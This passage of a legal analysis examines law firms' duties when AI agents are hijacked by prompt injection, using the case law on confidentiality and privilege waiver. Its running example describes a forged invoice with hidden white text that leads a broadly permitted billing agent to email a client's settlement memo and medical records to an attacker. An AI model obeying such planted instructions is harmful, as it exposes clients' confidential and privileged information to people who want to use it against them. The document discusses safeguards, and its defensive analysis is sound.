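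Courts have judged precautions separately from outcomes in cases about invented citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, as Leben recounts, the law firm Butler Snow avoided sanctions because it had AI policies, had warned its lawyers repeatedly and required them to verify output. The court sanctioned the individual lawyers who had ignored those safeguards. A firm with a hijacked agent could cite the case, but the comparison is limited because Butler Snow's lawyers disobeyed the firm, while a billing agent that can open every file is using access the firm gave it.

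An agreement with a client can give more weight to whether a leak occurs than Rule 1.6 does. Corporate clients often issue guidelines to their outside lawyers that are stricter than the ethics rules, and a firm that promises a client that no AI system will expose its documents has taken on more than the rule requires.

### Is it unreasonable to deploy a broadly empowered agent?

The case against the firm is that it took an avoidable risk with clients' secrets by letting an agent read outsiders' documents, search every client's file and send email. This rests on four premises: planted instructions are a publicly known weakness, vendors warn about them, no defence removes the danger, and narrower tools can do the same work. All four are largely true, but some prove much less than they seem to.

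By late 2026 the danger was hard to deny, and bar associations were still issuing guidance on agents. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on agents and other systems authorised to act. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that Florida's proposed opinion describes an agent with broad access whose only assignment is to manage a lawyer's calendar. The agent could direct other agents to review the lawyer's email and record meetings. A lawyer who doesn't understand the risks of each task could soon be breaking the rules. The Florida Bar has not adopted the opinion, and a final vote is unlikely before spring 2027.

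Publicity makes a risk foreseeable, which is not the same as unreasonable. Everyone knows about phishing, and firms still use email.

A vendor's warning against a particular use is much better evidence than a general warning. OpenAI's admission that developers may never fully solve prompt injection applies to every agent, so a firm can't use it to decide which set-ups to avoid. Companies also have a legal interest in warning about nearly everything. LLRX quotes a more specific warning about Anthropic's browser agent. A lawyer who connected that agent to client files anyway would need a good reason, preferably one written down at the time.

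No defence is complete, but this is the weakest of the four premises as an argument about ethics because Rule 1.6(c) doesn't require perfect security. If it did, lawyers would have to give up email, cloud storage and paper files in locked offices.

The ABA faced a similar question in 1999, when its committee decided in Formal Opinion 99-413 that lawyers could use unencrypted email for ordinary client matters without asking each client. Leben explains that the committee knew system administrators at an email provider could read messages, but accepted this because federal law and the providers' own policies limited what the administrators could do. The committee also noted that commercial couriers, too, reserve the right to inspect packages. New Hampshire's ethics committee later reached a similar conclusion about cloud storage, provided that lawyers took reasonable steps.

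This history helps a firm with an agent that has narrow permissions more than a firm with one that has broad permissions. Law and contract restrain an email provider's staff, who have jobs to lose, but do very little to restrain an anonymous criminal. The main limit on what a planted instruction can achieve is therefore the agent's permissions. Hijacking a firm-wide agent can also expose more than intercepting an email, because the attacker can have the agent look for the most damaging document the firm holds. Even in 1999, the committee told lawyers to consult the client before emailing highly sensitive material.

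The remaining consideration, that narrower tools exist, matters most because Comment 18 directly addresses additional safeguards. Leben objects that if every security improvement became compulsory as soon as a vendor sold it, the minimum standard would rise with each more expensive version. He is worried about solo and small-firm lawyers, who often cannot get the contracts that large firms negotiate, and he notes that Opinion 512 omits cost from its list of the Comment 18 factors.

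This is a good answer to a regulator who expects every firm to buy the most secure product on the market, but it doesn't answer a complaint about permissions well, because restricting a billing agent to billing records may require no purchase, only changing settings and tidying folders. In its 2020 opinion, the State Bar of California said that some precautions, such as software that locates and locks a lost device, are so readily available and easy to use that failing to adopt them could be unreasonable. If a product has no setting that limits its access, the firm can keep client files somewhere the product can't reach.

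Leben's example of acceptable practice also supports limiting what an agent can access. He imagines a lawyer with thousands of pages of medical records to summarise before a deadline. She sets up a separate workspace, uploads only the records the task needs, has the system replace names with pseudonyms, moves only the summaries into her main workspace and deletes the rest. Leben is concerned with what AI providers do with client information, not with hijacking, but these steps would also leave a hijacked agent much less to steal.

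The rules give firms credit for using agents to save clients money. Texas Opinion 705, for example, warns lawyers not to retreat unnecessarily from technology that could save clients significant time and money. But the last factor in Comment 18 is what clients would lose because of the safeguard, not everything they gain from the agent. Client A loses nothing if the billing agent can't open the settlement memo, whereas clients would lose something if the firm restricted an agent that checks for conflicts of interest.

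Using an agent that an attacker might hijack is not unreasonable in itself, but a firm probably acts unreasonably if it gives the agent sensitive files that the task doesn't need and also lets it send them out without supervision.

### Can the client agree to the risk?

In the passage Leben quotes, Opinion 512 requires consent only for AI tools "designed so that" their output "could lead directly or indirectly to the disclosure" of client information. The committee had in mind self-learning tools, which might repeat one client's information in an answer to somebody else. Leben reads the requirement narrowly. He thinks it depends on how the particular tool works and what its terms allow, so lawyers may not need consent for ordinary work with a product that doesn't train on client information.

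This reasoning may not apply to prompt injection. A hijacked agent leaks because someone attacked it, whereas a self-learning tool can leak while working normally. If lawyers needed consent for every tool a criminal might exploit, they would need it for email. The committee also limited its analysis to the tools of 2024.

On the other hand, the billing agent is designed to send email, and the planted instruction exploits that. The harm to the client could also be worse, because the hijacked agent delivers the whole memo to somebody who wanted it, while a self-learning tool might repeat a fragment of a client's information to a stranger who has no use for it. Leben's narrow reading doesn't help the firm much here, because an agent with all those powers has a bad risk profile even if its vendor never trains on client data. Opinion 512 probably doesn't require consent for injection risk as such,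 but a lawyer who chooses to leave a broad agent in place would be unwise to rely on that.

The State Bar of California avoids the difficulty by requiring informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a system that may present material risks to "confidentiality or security". Planted instructions are a security risk whether or not the tool learns from its users.

A line in the engagement letter saying that the firm may use AI is not enough. The ABA committee rejected such boilerplate in Opinion 512, because a client can't weigh a risk that nobody has described. The client needs to know why the lawyer wants to use the tool, which information it would expose, how others could use that information against the client, and how using the tool would benefit the client. Some newer notices would not be enough either. According to Robert, Florida's draft would have lawyers tell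 clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording them. Client B could receive both notices and still not know that a forged bill might lead an AI agent to release her medical records.

For the firm in the invoice example, an honest notice to Client B would be something like this:

> We use an AI program to process our bills. It can open the medical records you gave us, although it doesn't need them. Someone could send us a bill with hidden instructions that make the program email your records to a stranger. We have no reliable way to prevent this, and we might not notice. We could block the program from your file instead, at no cost to you.

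Few clients would agree to that, and few lawyers would want to send it. Drafting it is still useful, because a lawyer who can't explain why the agent needs the records should remove its access instead of asking for consent. Clients would more easily accept a notice about a restricted agent. It would list the records the agent can open, identify who checks its emails, and describe the remaining risk.

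One client's consent also doesn't cover another client's files. A firm relying on consent to justify a firm-wide agent would need it from every client whose files the agent can open, or a technical barrier that keeps the agent out of the other clients' files. Consent doesn't excuse the lawyer from understanding the tool.

### The invoice example under two configurations

In the loose configuration, the agent has the powers described earlier. In the tight one, a bookkeeper picks the matter, and the agent can open only that matter's billing records and email only registered suppliers. A person approves any message with an attachment.

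| Factor in Comment 18 | Loose configuration | Tight configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Settlement memo, medical records and everything else the firm holds | Bills, the expert's engagement letter and the agreed budget |
| Likelihood of disclosure without more safeguards | Possibly low for any one document, but a single success exposes every file | Lower, since an attacker also needs a registered address and an inattentive approver |
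| Cost of more safeguards | Mostly staff time | Higher, for example a redesigned agent |
| Difficulty | Modest if the document system can enforce limits | Considerable for a ten-lawyer firm |
| Effect on work for clients | Almost none | Growing delays for little extra safety |

A disciplinary authority would probably find that the loose configuration violated Rule 1.6(c). The firm's best defence would be that it bought a reputable product whose model rarely follows planted instructions. But the factors include what further safeguards would have achieved, and a cheap one would have kept both documents out of reach. Client B has the stronger complaint, because the firm had no reason to give a billing agent access to B's medical records, whereas it could at least say that the invoice related to Client A's case.

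The tight configuration can fail as well. An attacker might take over a registered expert's mailbox and send a bill with a visible request for a copy of the agreed budget. The agent drafts the reply, the bookkeeper approves it because the name is familiar, and Client A's opponent learns how much A is prepared to spend on its expert. That information is confidential and leaking it could hurt A, but the firm has probably complied with the rule.

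A harder case lies between the two. Suppose the agent can open everything in Client A's matter and a person must approve every email, but a tired bookkeeper approves one with the settlement memo attached. Much would depend on whether the firm had ever tested the approval step, for instance with a message carrying the wrong attachment, and on how easily it could have kept the agent from opening the memo. Most states require clear and convincing evidence of a violation before they discipline a lawyer. That standard might protect this firm, but probably not the one with the loose configuration.

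## Does a theft through an agent waive attorney-client privilege?

Theft alone usually does not waive attorney-client privilege. But many courts also ask whether the holder took reasonable precautions, and a firm would struggle to show that it did if its billing agent could search every file and send email to anyone. No court appears to have ruled on a theft through a hijacked agent, so a judge would have to reason from cases about stolen memos, leaks to newspapers and files shared by mistake.

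In the invoice example, the firm lets an AI company's system process Client A's settlement memo, and the hijacked agent later emails the memo to a stranger. A's opponent could argue that either event ended the privilege. Client B's medical records raise a different problem, because ordinary records don't become privileged when a client gives them to a lawyer. State law may separately protect what a patient tells a doctor.

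### A defendant and a consumer chatbot

The leading American ruling on giving information to an AI company concerns Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to. He gave Claude some information he had learned from them, and later shared the results with them. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

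Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, let the government read them. The New York federal judge gave three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not communications between a client and counsel.
- They were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect what users typed and what Claude answered, train on both, and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
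- Heppner did not use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because he acted on his own initiative, what counted was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

Rakoff thought the last point was a closer question than the others. He wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to a line of cases that began with *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an appeals court extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

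Most of this has little to do with Client A's memo, which was a communication between lawyer and client, made for legal advice, before any AI system touched it. But in a footnote that could hurt A, Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he waived the privilege by giving it to an AI company's chatbot, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

The body of the opinion is narrower than that sentence, which, read alone, would also threaten privilege for every firm that stores its files with a cloud company. The court wrote that the exchanges lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner used an outside company's platform but also because of the privacy policy. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the case to mean that using AI automatically waives privilege. In the National Law Review's reading, the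 result depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of direction from a lawyer, and changing either would change the analysis.

### Warner, and the criticism of Heppner

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench, a Detroit magistrate judge reached the opposite result on work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the plaintiff represented herself and used ChatGPT to help with her drafting. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI, which Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti called "a fishing expedition" into her thought process, according to JD Supra's *Landmark AI Rulings Impacting All*. He held that work-product protection ends only when the holder discloses material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Akin Gump's *Federal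 Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* summarizes his view that AI platforms are tools, not adversaries.

The two decisions conflict less than Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) suggests when it calls them the first real federal split over generative AI and privilege. As McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out, Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. The judges disagreed about work product, but on different facts. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, and Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. The Michigan plaintiff had no lawyer, and the federal civil rules expressly protect material that a party prepares for litigation. McGuireWoods was still surprised that Rakoff rejected the work-product claim, and Rakoff acknowledged that he was disagreeing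 with an earlier decision from his own court.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed. They argue that, on Rakoff's reasoning, a defendant who needs an AI translator to communicate would lose the privilege. This is a good objection to the footnote, since a client doesn't give up secrecy by needing a translator, but it is weaker against the result because Heppner wasn't using Claude to talk to his lawyers. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision on roughly that ground, treating a chatbot as something a person converses with rather than a neutral instrument.

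Later rulings have not all followed Rakoff. *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (גיל, 2026), published in the Israeli newspaper Globes in June, reported that a Texas court had upheld protection for a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* binds other federal judges, so a firm can't be sure which approach a judge will take.

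### The Upper Tribunal on "open" tools

A British tribunal was blunter than either American judge. In *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal (2026), which hears immigration appeals, said that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to an "open-source" AI tool, with ChatGPT as its example, puts them on the internet in the public domain, which breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It added that such conduct might justify referring the lawyer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and should in any event be reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

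Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on what happens to privilege when someone puts privileged material into an AI tool. The tribunal made the comment while using its power to discipline lawyers who appear before it, in a case about invented citations and supervision. No privileged document was in dispute, so the comment is not a ruling on the point. The Law Gazette accepts that later courts may qualify the statement, but argues that it leaves lawyers little excuse for using open tools with privileged material.

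The tribunal's description is also technically inaccurate. "Open-source" normally means that anyone can inspect the software's code, which isn't true of ChatGPT, and typing a memo into a chat window doesn't publish it on the internet. The tribunal seems to have meant a tool that doesn't promise users confidentiality. It contrasted such tools with closed ones that don't place information in the public domain, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open Source AI Tools*. Understood that way, the statement is close to what Rakoff said about privacy terms.

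### Why a firm's contracted tool may be treated differently

A law firm that buys an agent normally gets different terms from those Heppner accepted. The vendor may promise to keep client data confidential, not to train on it, and to delete it when the contract ends. The firm's lawyers also choose the tool and direct its work. The National Law Review singles out these two facts, the vendor's terms and the lawyers' direction, and here both favour the client. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* reads Rakoff's remark about a lawyer's agent as an invitation to make this argument.

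The argument works better for some agents than for others. An agent that analyses A's documents so that A's lawyer can advise on settlement resembles the accountant in *Kovel*. A billing agent does not, because paying an expert has nothing to do with giving A legal advice. It is more like the copying and storage companies that law firms and their clients have used for years.

In two Virginia cases discussed below, neither the Virginia Supreme Court in the first nor the reviewing federal judge in the second treated an outside company's access as a waiver in itself. One privilege holder had an outside firm copy its records, and the other stored a privileged file on the servers of Box, an online storage company. Both disputes depended on how the opponent got the document. Letting a contracted provider process the memo, the first event in the invoice example, therefore probably doesn't waive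 the privilege. The firm should be able to produce the contract, though, because a judge who follows *Heppner* will want to read the terms.

### What courts do with stolen documents

Whether the theft itself waives privilege is a harder question. In the classic cases, someone steals or leaks a privileged document, and the privilege holder's opponent then asks to use it. *Dukes et al v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2013) shows what a well-prepared holder can prove.

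In 1995 the law firm Akin Gump wrote Wal-Mart a memo on pay and promotion gaps between men and women, estimating that the company's exposure in a class action could reach $740 million for a single year. Fifteen years later somebody leaked the memo to the New York Times, which reported its findings while women who worked for Wal-Mart were suing over the same subject. Eight months after that, one of the women's lawyers received a copy in an envelope with no return address.

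The women argued that the leak had destroyed the privilege and that the court should infer that Wal-Mart had been careless. The court rejected both arguments. Wal-Mart had sworn evidence that it made five numbered originals, marked every page as privileged, gave copies to a small group with instructions not to forward them, locked up the paper versions and kept the electronic ones behind the legal department's own firewall. Because Wal-Mart had taken reasonable steps and had not authorised the disclosure, it kept the privilege, even though its spokesman had told the newspaper that the memo was "stale" and "deeply flawed".

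*Dukes* relied on several similar decisions. A court in Ohio had upheld the privilege for an employee's diary, kept at the direction of outside lawyers, after a newspaper published extracts. A court in Arizona had done the same for a government corporation's memo that leaked to the Washington Post, although nobody could explain the leak. Mandelbaum Barrett's *When the Breach Hits the Docket* adds a 1979 Minnesota case, *In re Grand Jury Proceedings (Berkley & Co.)*, in which a former employee had stolen the company's documents. The firm concludes from these cases that privilege survives a hack as long as the victim keeps treating the documents as confidential and takes proper remedial action.

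Some courts have been less forgiving than this trend suggests. In an investors' lawsuit in Arkansas, also against Wal-Mart, privileged documents about an internal investigation had appeared on the websites of the New York Times and of Congress. The court held that Wal-Mart had lost the privilege in those documents "regardless of whether the publication of these documents was unauthorized" (quoted in McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*). The loss did not extend to the rest of the investigation. Across the two cases, Wal-Mart kept the privilege in a memo that a newspaper had described but lost it in documents that websites had posted in full. That difference might explain the two results better than any difference in doctrine.

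Lutkus and Stanzick (2021), in *Ransomware with Data Exfiltration and Threatened Leak Extortion*, collect cases in which the privilege holder's own conduct mattered. In *Suburban Sew 'N Sweep*, an Illinois case about papers left in a rubbish container, the court observed that the client or lawyer could have prevented disclosure by destroying the papers or making them illegible first. In *United States v. de la Jara*, police took a privileged document during a search. The defendant hadn't handed it over voluntarily, but he lost the privilege because he didn't use the legal means available to get it back.

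Lutkus and Stanzick also suggest that a court might find that a victim who refuses to pay a ransom has failed to protect its documents, though they note that no court had decided the question when they wrote. The suggestion looks weak, because a victim who pays gets only a criminal's promise to delete a copy.

Even if privilege survives the theft, it may not stop others from using a stolen document. Jones Day's *No Privilege for Stolen Documents* (2019) describes an Australian decision under which privilege lets its holder refuse to produce a document, but does not by itself give the holder a right to stop others from using it once they have it. To get an order preventing that use, a client there needs another legal basis, such as an obligation of confidentiality. American judges have more often used their control over the lawsuit to exclude such documents.

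### What courts do with careless disclosures

Other cases concern privilege holders who released a document by mistake. *Walton v. Mid-Atlantic Spine Specialists* (Millette, 2010) set Virginia's test for these cases. A surgeon, Jeffrey Moore, had written to his lawyer that he might have looked at the wrong X-ray when treating a patient's broken wrist. He kept the letter in a white binder and the medical records in separate manila folders. When an outside copying service collected records in response to a subpoena, the letter somehow went out with them. The patient sued Moore and wanted to show the jury the letter.

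Justice Millette distinguished involuntary disclosure from inadvertent disclosure. A disclosure is involuntary if another person causes it through crime or bad faith, without the privilege holder's consent. It is inadvertent if the holder hands something over by mistake, or unknowingly gives access to it by failing to take sufficient precautions. The holder's intent doesn't settle which kind it is, because otherwise every unwanted disclosure would count as involuntary.

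After an inadvertent disclosure, a Virginia court weighs five factors: the precautions taken, the time taken to rectify the error, the scope of discovery, the extent of the disclosure, and whether the privilege holder is using the privilege to mislead. The surgeon lost on all five. Nobody had marked the letter as privileged or checked the copied records before they were sent out. The defence waited well over a year to act after an answer from the patient's side had mentioned the letter by date. At trial the surgeon testified that the wrist's alignment had looked good, and the jury never learned that he had told his lawyer he might have been looking at an older X-ray.

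The court in *Walton* expressly avoided two simpler rules. One, often attributed to the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, is that any disclosure ends the privilege. The other is that negligence never waives it, because waiver should require a deliberate choice. A client in A's position would much prefer the second rule, because A did nothing wrong and *Walton* leaves the client exposed to its lawyers' mistakes.

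### One leak, two rulings

*Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home* is the most useful case for a firm that uses an AI agent, because two judges disagreed about whether a user who misunderstood the technology had been careful.

A funeral home in Virginia burned down in 2014. Its insurer, Harleysville, suspected arson. An investigator at Harleysville's parent company put surveillance video in a Box folder and emailed a link to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, a body that helps insurers fight fraud. Seven months later he put the whole claims file, including lawyers' reports, in the same folder and sent the link to Harleysville's lawyers, not realising it was the same link he had sent the Bureau. When the funeral home's lawyers subpoenaed the Bureau's records, they received his old email, clicked on the link and found the claims file.

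The magistrate judge found a waiver in February 2017. Coverage Opinions' *Insurer Sends Claims File, Using Non-Password Protected Link, Waives Attorney-Client Privilege* (2017) quotes extracts from her ruling. The folder had no password, and she compared using it to leaving the file "on a bench in the public square". She saw no evidence of any precautions. She reasoned that a company may choose whether to adopt a new technology, but if it does, it is responsible for making sure its employees understand how the technology works and whether it lets outsiders in.

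Jones (2017), in *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home, Inc*, reversed her on waiver that October, after hearing more evidence. The link ended in 32 random characters, each a letter or digit, which gives 36³² (about 6.3 × 10⁴⁹) possible links, so nobody could have found the folder by chance. Jones thought a briefcase buried somewhere in a large park was a better comparison than one left on a bench. He also gave weight to the investigator's belief that the earlier link had expired and that the new one was unique. The investigator was new to Box and had no technical background. Within days of learning that the other side had the file, Harleysville's lawyers asked for it to be destroyed. For these reasons, Jones upheld both the privilege and the work-product protection.

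The arithmetic is correct but not very relevant, because nobody guessed the link. The opponent got in because the investigator had already given the same link to somebody else, and making a link harder to guess doesn't protect against that. Jones's decision makes more sense as one about honest mistakes with an unfamiliar product.

A law firm shouldn't count on similar patience. By late 2026, bar guidance, security agencies and at least one court had warned lawyers about agents or the documents agents read, so a claim of unfamiliarity would be unconvincing. The comparison with a buried briefcase also fails for the broad billing agent, because an attacker needs only the address of the billing inbox, which the firm prints on its letters to suppliers. After that, only the model's tendency to ignore planted text protects A's memo, and that tendency varies widely with the set-up. The magistrate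 judge's approach would be very bad for this firm. Jones's would be less bad, but he too required reasonable precautions.

### A third party's crime, or the firm's own disclosure?

Client A's lawyers would argue that a criminal took the memo. The attacker wrote the instruction, chose what kind of document to look for and supplied the address to send it to. If a swindler phones a secretary, pretends to be a partner and asks for a memo by fax, most people would say he obtained it by fraud, even though the secretary sent it. In *Walton*'s terms, another person accomplished the disclosure through crime or bad faith, and the holder did not consent.

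Jones's opinion gives the opponent a good answer. Harleysville had also argued that its disclosure was involuntary because the other side's lawyers had behaved badly. Jones replied that a document "is disclosed by the person who sends it", not by the person who receives it. Here, the firm's agent sent A's memo from the firm's account, with permissions the firm had granted. Under *Walton*, a disclosure is also inadvertent when a holder unknowingly gives access by failing to take precautions, and a firm that gave its billing agent broad permissions fits that description quite well.

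The first argument seems better on this point. The funeral home's lawyers found Harleysville's file in the folder and had done nothing to make Harleysville put it there. In the invoice example, nothing would have left the firm without the attacker's text, so the attacker did much more than receive a document. An agent that anyone's text can steer also doesn't fit well as the person who "sends" in Jones's sense.

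But a holder who persuades the court to call the disclosure involuntary may still lose the motion. *Dukes* called the leak involuntary and still examined Wal-Mart's precautions at length. Lutkus and Stanzick conclude from the cases that a holder keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable care against eavesdropping or theft, whichever label the court uses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon quotes a stern version of this rule, under which courts give holders "no greater protection" than "their own precautions warrant". The label would matter most in a court that reads *Walton* as ending the inquiry once it finds a crime.

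The firm's evidence would also matter, since the party claiming privilege usually has to show that it did not waive it. The trial judge in *Walton* called the disclosure involuntary because nobody could explain it, and the Virginia Supreme Court reversed. A firm that kept the PDF with its white text, and a log linking that PDF to the search and the email, could show that an attack took place. Without them, the court would see only a privileged memo that the firm's own system had emailed to a stranger.

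### Where Rule 502 helps

Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) protects against waiver by mistake. Under it, a disclosure doesn't waive privilege or work-product protection if three things are true:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder took reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error, which can include notifying a party that received the material in discovery.

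The rule applies only to a disclosure made "in a federal proceeding" or to a federal office or agency, but it then applies even if state law governs the underlying claim. A billing agent's email to a criminal is not naturally described as made in a federal proceeding, even if A's lawsuit is pending in federal court at the time, because the email is not a step in that lawsuit.

A can cite *Harleysville*, where Jones applied Rule 502(b) to the work-product claim even though the investigator had uploaded the file for his own side's lawyers, not for the court or the opponent. Jones didn't discuss whether this was a disclosure in the proceeding. But that leak was tied to the case far more closely than a theft through a planted invoice would be, because the lawsuit was already under way and the funeral home's lawyers got the link through a subpoena in it. The better reading is that Rule 502(b)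 does not cover the theft.

A judge who agreed would apply the ordinary law of waiver, which for the privilege is state law if A's claim arises under state law. In many places that would change little. The committee that drafted Rule 502 said the rule followed the majority view, and Virginia's five factors cover much the same things. But A would be worse off in a court that still treats any disclosure as a waiver, because Rule 502(b) would no longer override that approach.

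The rule also helps limit how much protection is lost. A holder who deliberately discloses one privileged document may have to disclose others on the same subject. As the court in *Dukes* noted, the drafters of Rule 502(a) said that an inadvertent disclosure can never have that effect. Rule 502(a) has the same limit on where the disclosure happens, but the Arkansas court reached a similar result for documents that leaked to the press. At worst, A would probably lose protection only for the memo, not for the lawyer's other writing about settlement.

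Rule 502(d) gives stronger protection. It lets a federal court order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation pending before the court" waives nothing, and the order then binds everyone in every other federal or state proceeding. The order can be written so that the privilege holder need not prove it was careful. If A's lawyers use an agent to prepare their document production, and text planted in the opponent's documents makes the agent include the settlement memo, a well-drafted 502(d) order would fully cover that disclosure.

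It is much less certain that an order could cover the invoice theft. A's lawyers could argue that the disclosure was connected with the litigation because the bill named the lawsuit and the memo existed only because of it. The opponent would argue that "connected" refers to exchanges in the case, not to crimes against one side's accounts department. A lawyer could ask the judge at the start to cover unauthorised access expressly, and the judge might agree, but the clause would be open to challenge. No order can create a privilege that never existed, and an order in A's case would not protect Client B, whose matter is unrelated.

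No part of Rule 502 applies to the thief. Mandelbaum Barrett points out that a court can't make an unknown hacker return files, but it can forbid the parties to use them, supervise privilege disputes, and require lawyers and clients to certify that they have destroyed their copies.

### Work product is harder to lose

Privilege covers the terms A said it would accept. The lawyer's assessment of the weak points in A's case is work product as well.

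*Warner* applied to AI companies the same adversary test that had kept Dow's documents protected in *Deloitte*. An AI provider has no stake in A's lawsuit, so letting it process the memo shouldn't waive work-product protection, even in a court that accepts Rakoff's footnote. Rakoff's reason for denying Heppner protection wouldn't apply either, because A's lawyer wrote the memo. Patti's order also quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the work-product doctrine covers material prepared by "agents for the attorney", though those agents were people.

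The adversary test may favor the client less when the recipient is a thief. A misdirected email usually reaches somebody with no interest in the case. A planted invoice that names A's lawsuit and asks for documents about it probably comes from somebody who wants to use them against A, or to sell them to somebody who does. The opponent could therefore argue that the firm's carelessness had made the memo likely to reach an adversary.

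That argument ought to fail, because the rule is about holders who choose to share material and accept the risk of where it goes, and the firm didn't choose to share the memo. But Jones applied a test of reasonable care to work product, so the protection is not absolute. Even if A lost it, a court might be more reluctant to expose the lawyer's assessment than the terms, because courts guard lawyers' mental impressions most closely.

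### The opponent who receives the memo

Model Rule 4.4(b) requires a lawyer who receives a document relating to a client's case, and who knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently, to promptly notify the sender. The rule does not itself require the lawyer to return the document or stop reading it, and leaves those decisions to other law and the lawyer's judgement.

Rule 4.4(b) probably doesn't cover A's memo. A Comment to the rule says that it does not deal with documents that the sender may have obtained improperly. McGuireWoods' *May Litigants Advance Their Case Using Purloined Privileged Documents?* likewise says that the rules on inadvertently sent documents don't bind a lawyer who receives stolen ones. To invoke the rule, A's lawyers would call the disclosure a mistake, which conflicts with calling it a crime to preserve the privilege. They could argue the two positions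 in the alternative, but a judge would notice the conflict.

A lawyer who treated the gap as permission would run a serious risk. In *Mayorga v. Ronaldo*, a woman accused the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo of sexual assault and tried to undo a confidential settlement, and her lawyer relied on stolen privileged documents. The Nevada federal court dismissed her claim. It also rejected the argument that Ronaldo had waived privilege by not listing the stolen documents in a formal log, calling that a "gotcha" result that the rules can't have intended.

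Jones found no conduct rule that directly covered the situation in *Harleysville* either, but he still held that the funeral home's lawyers had behaved improperly. They had seen that the documents were marked as privileged, called the state bar's ethics hotline, decided on their own that Harleysville had waived privilege, and given copies to the lawyers in a related criminal case. When they later produced the claims file among tens of thousands of pages, it was in a folder named "NICB Video". Jones relied on a Virginia ethics opinion that requires prompt notice to the other side, and on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45. Under that rule, a party told that subpoenaed material is privileged must return it, destroy it, or set it aside until a court decides the claim.

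Jones declined to remove the funeral home's lawyers from the case. They had read the whole file, knowing what it was, and had not told Harleysville's lawyers. But the file contained no decisive document, losing its lawyers would have hurt the funeral home, and the leak had begun with Harleysville's mistake. Jones instead barred the funeral home from using the privileged material, or anything derived from it, in that lawsuit or a related civil one. Its lawyers also had to certify that future document productions and discovery responses were not based on what they had read. Jones suggested that an actual theft would strengthen the case for disqualification, since the victim would not be at fault.

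The lawyer in *Dukes* took the safer course. He read only the memo's heading, had a colleague lock it away and told Wal-Mart's lawyers two days later. He then asked the court whether he could use it. He lost the motion but stayed on the case, with his reputation intact.

An order like Jones's would protect A better at trial than in negotiation. If the memo says that A would accept $400,000, the opponent can refuse to offer more without ever putting that figure in evidence. Jones quoted another court's admission that even severe sanctions "cannot erase" what lawyers have learned. A judge therefore has reason to consider disqualification more seriously when the stolen document sets out a client's bargaining position.

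### The invoice example under each approach

The table compares the firm whose billing agent had broad powers with a careful firm that used the tight configuration described earlier. At the careful firm, a clerk misfiled the memo among A's bills, and an attacker who had taken over an expert's mailbox tricked both the agent and the approver. Each row assumes the firm acted promptly once it discovered the theft.

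| Approach to waiver | Privilege in A's memo, firm with the broad agent | Privilege in A's memo, careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Any disclosure to an outsider waives | Lost | Lost |
| Publication waives, whoever published | Survives unless somebody publishes the memo | The same |
| An outsider's crime never waives | Survives, if the judge treats the attacker as the discloser | The same |
| Theft does not waive if the holder took reasonable precautions | Probably lost | Survives |
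| Inadvertent disclosure, judged by several factors | More likely lost than not | Probably survives |
| Only a deliberate choice waives | Survives | Survives |

The row on inadvertent disclosure is the hardest to predict. For the firm with the broad agent, the precautions weigh strongly towards waiver. The extent of the disclosure weighs against it if only the thief and the opponent have the memo, as does the fact that nobody has used the privilege to mislead a jury. Timing might also weigh against waiver, because Jones counted from the day Harleysville learned of the leak, not the day it happened. But a judge who thinks a firm should have been reading its agent's log might count from an earlier date.

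Judges may also be reluctant to find a waiver if the opponent can't explain how it got the memo, because a ruling against A would reward whoever planted the invoice and encourage others to try the same thing. If A can show that the opponent took part in the theft, the waiver argument should fail. A judge who has no evidence about the source, and who sees that the firm let a billing program open every client's secrets, has much less reason to be generous to A. In that case A's best hope would be to keep the lawyer's assessment out as work product. The terms A was willing to accept might still be admitted, subject to the separate rules that limit the use of settlement discussions as evidence.

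## What do courts and data regulators require beyond the bar rules?

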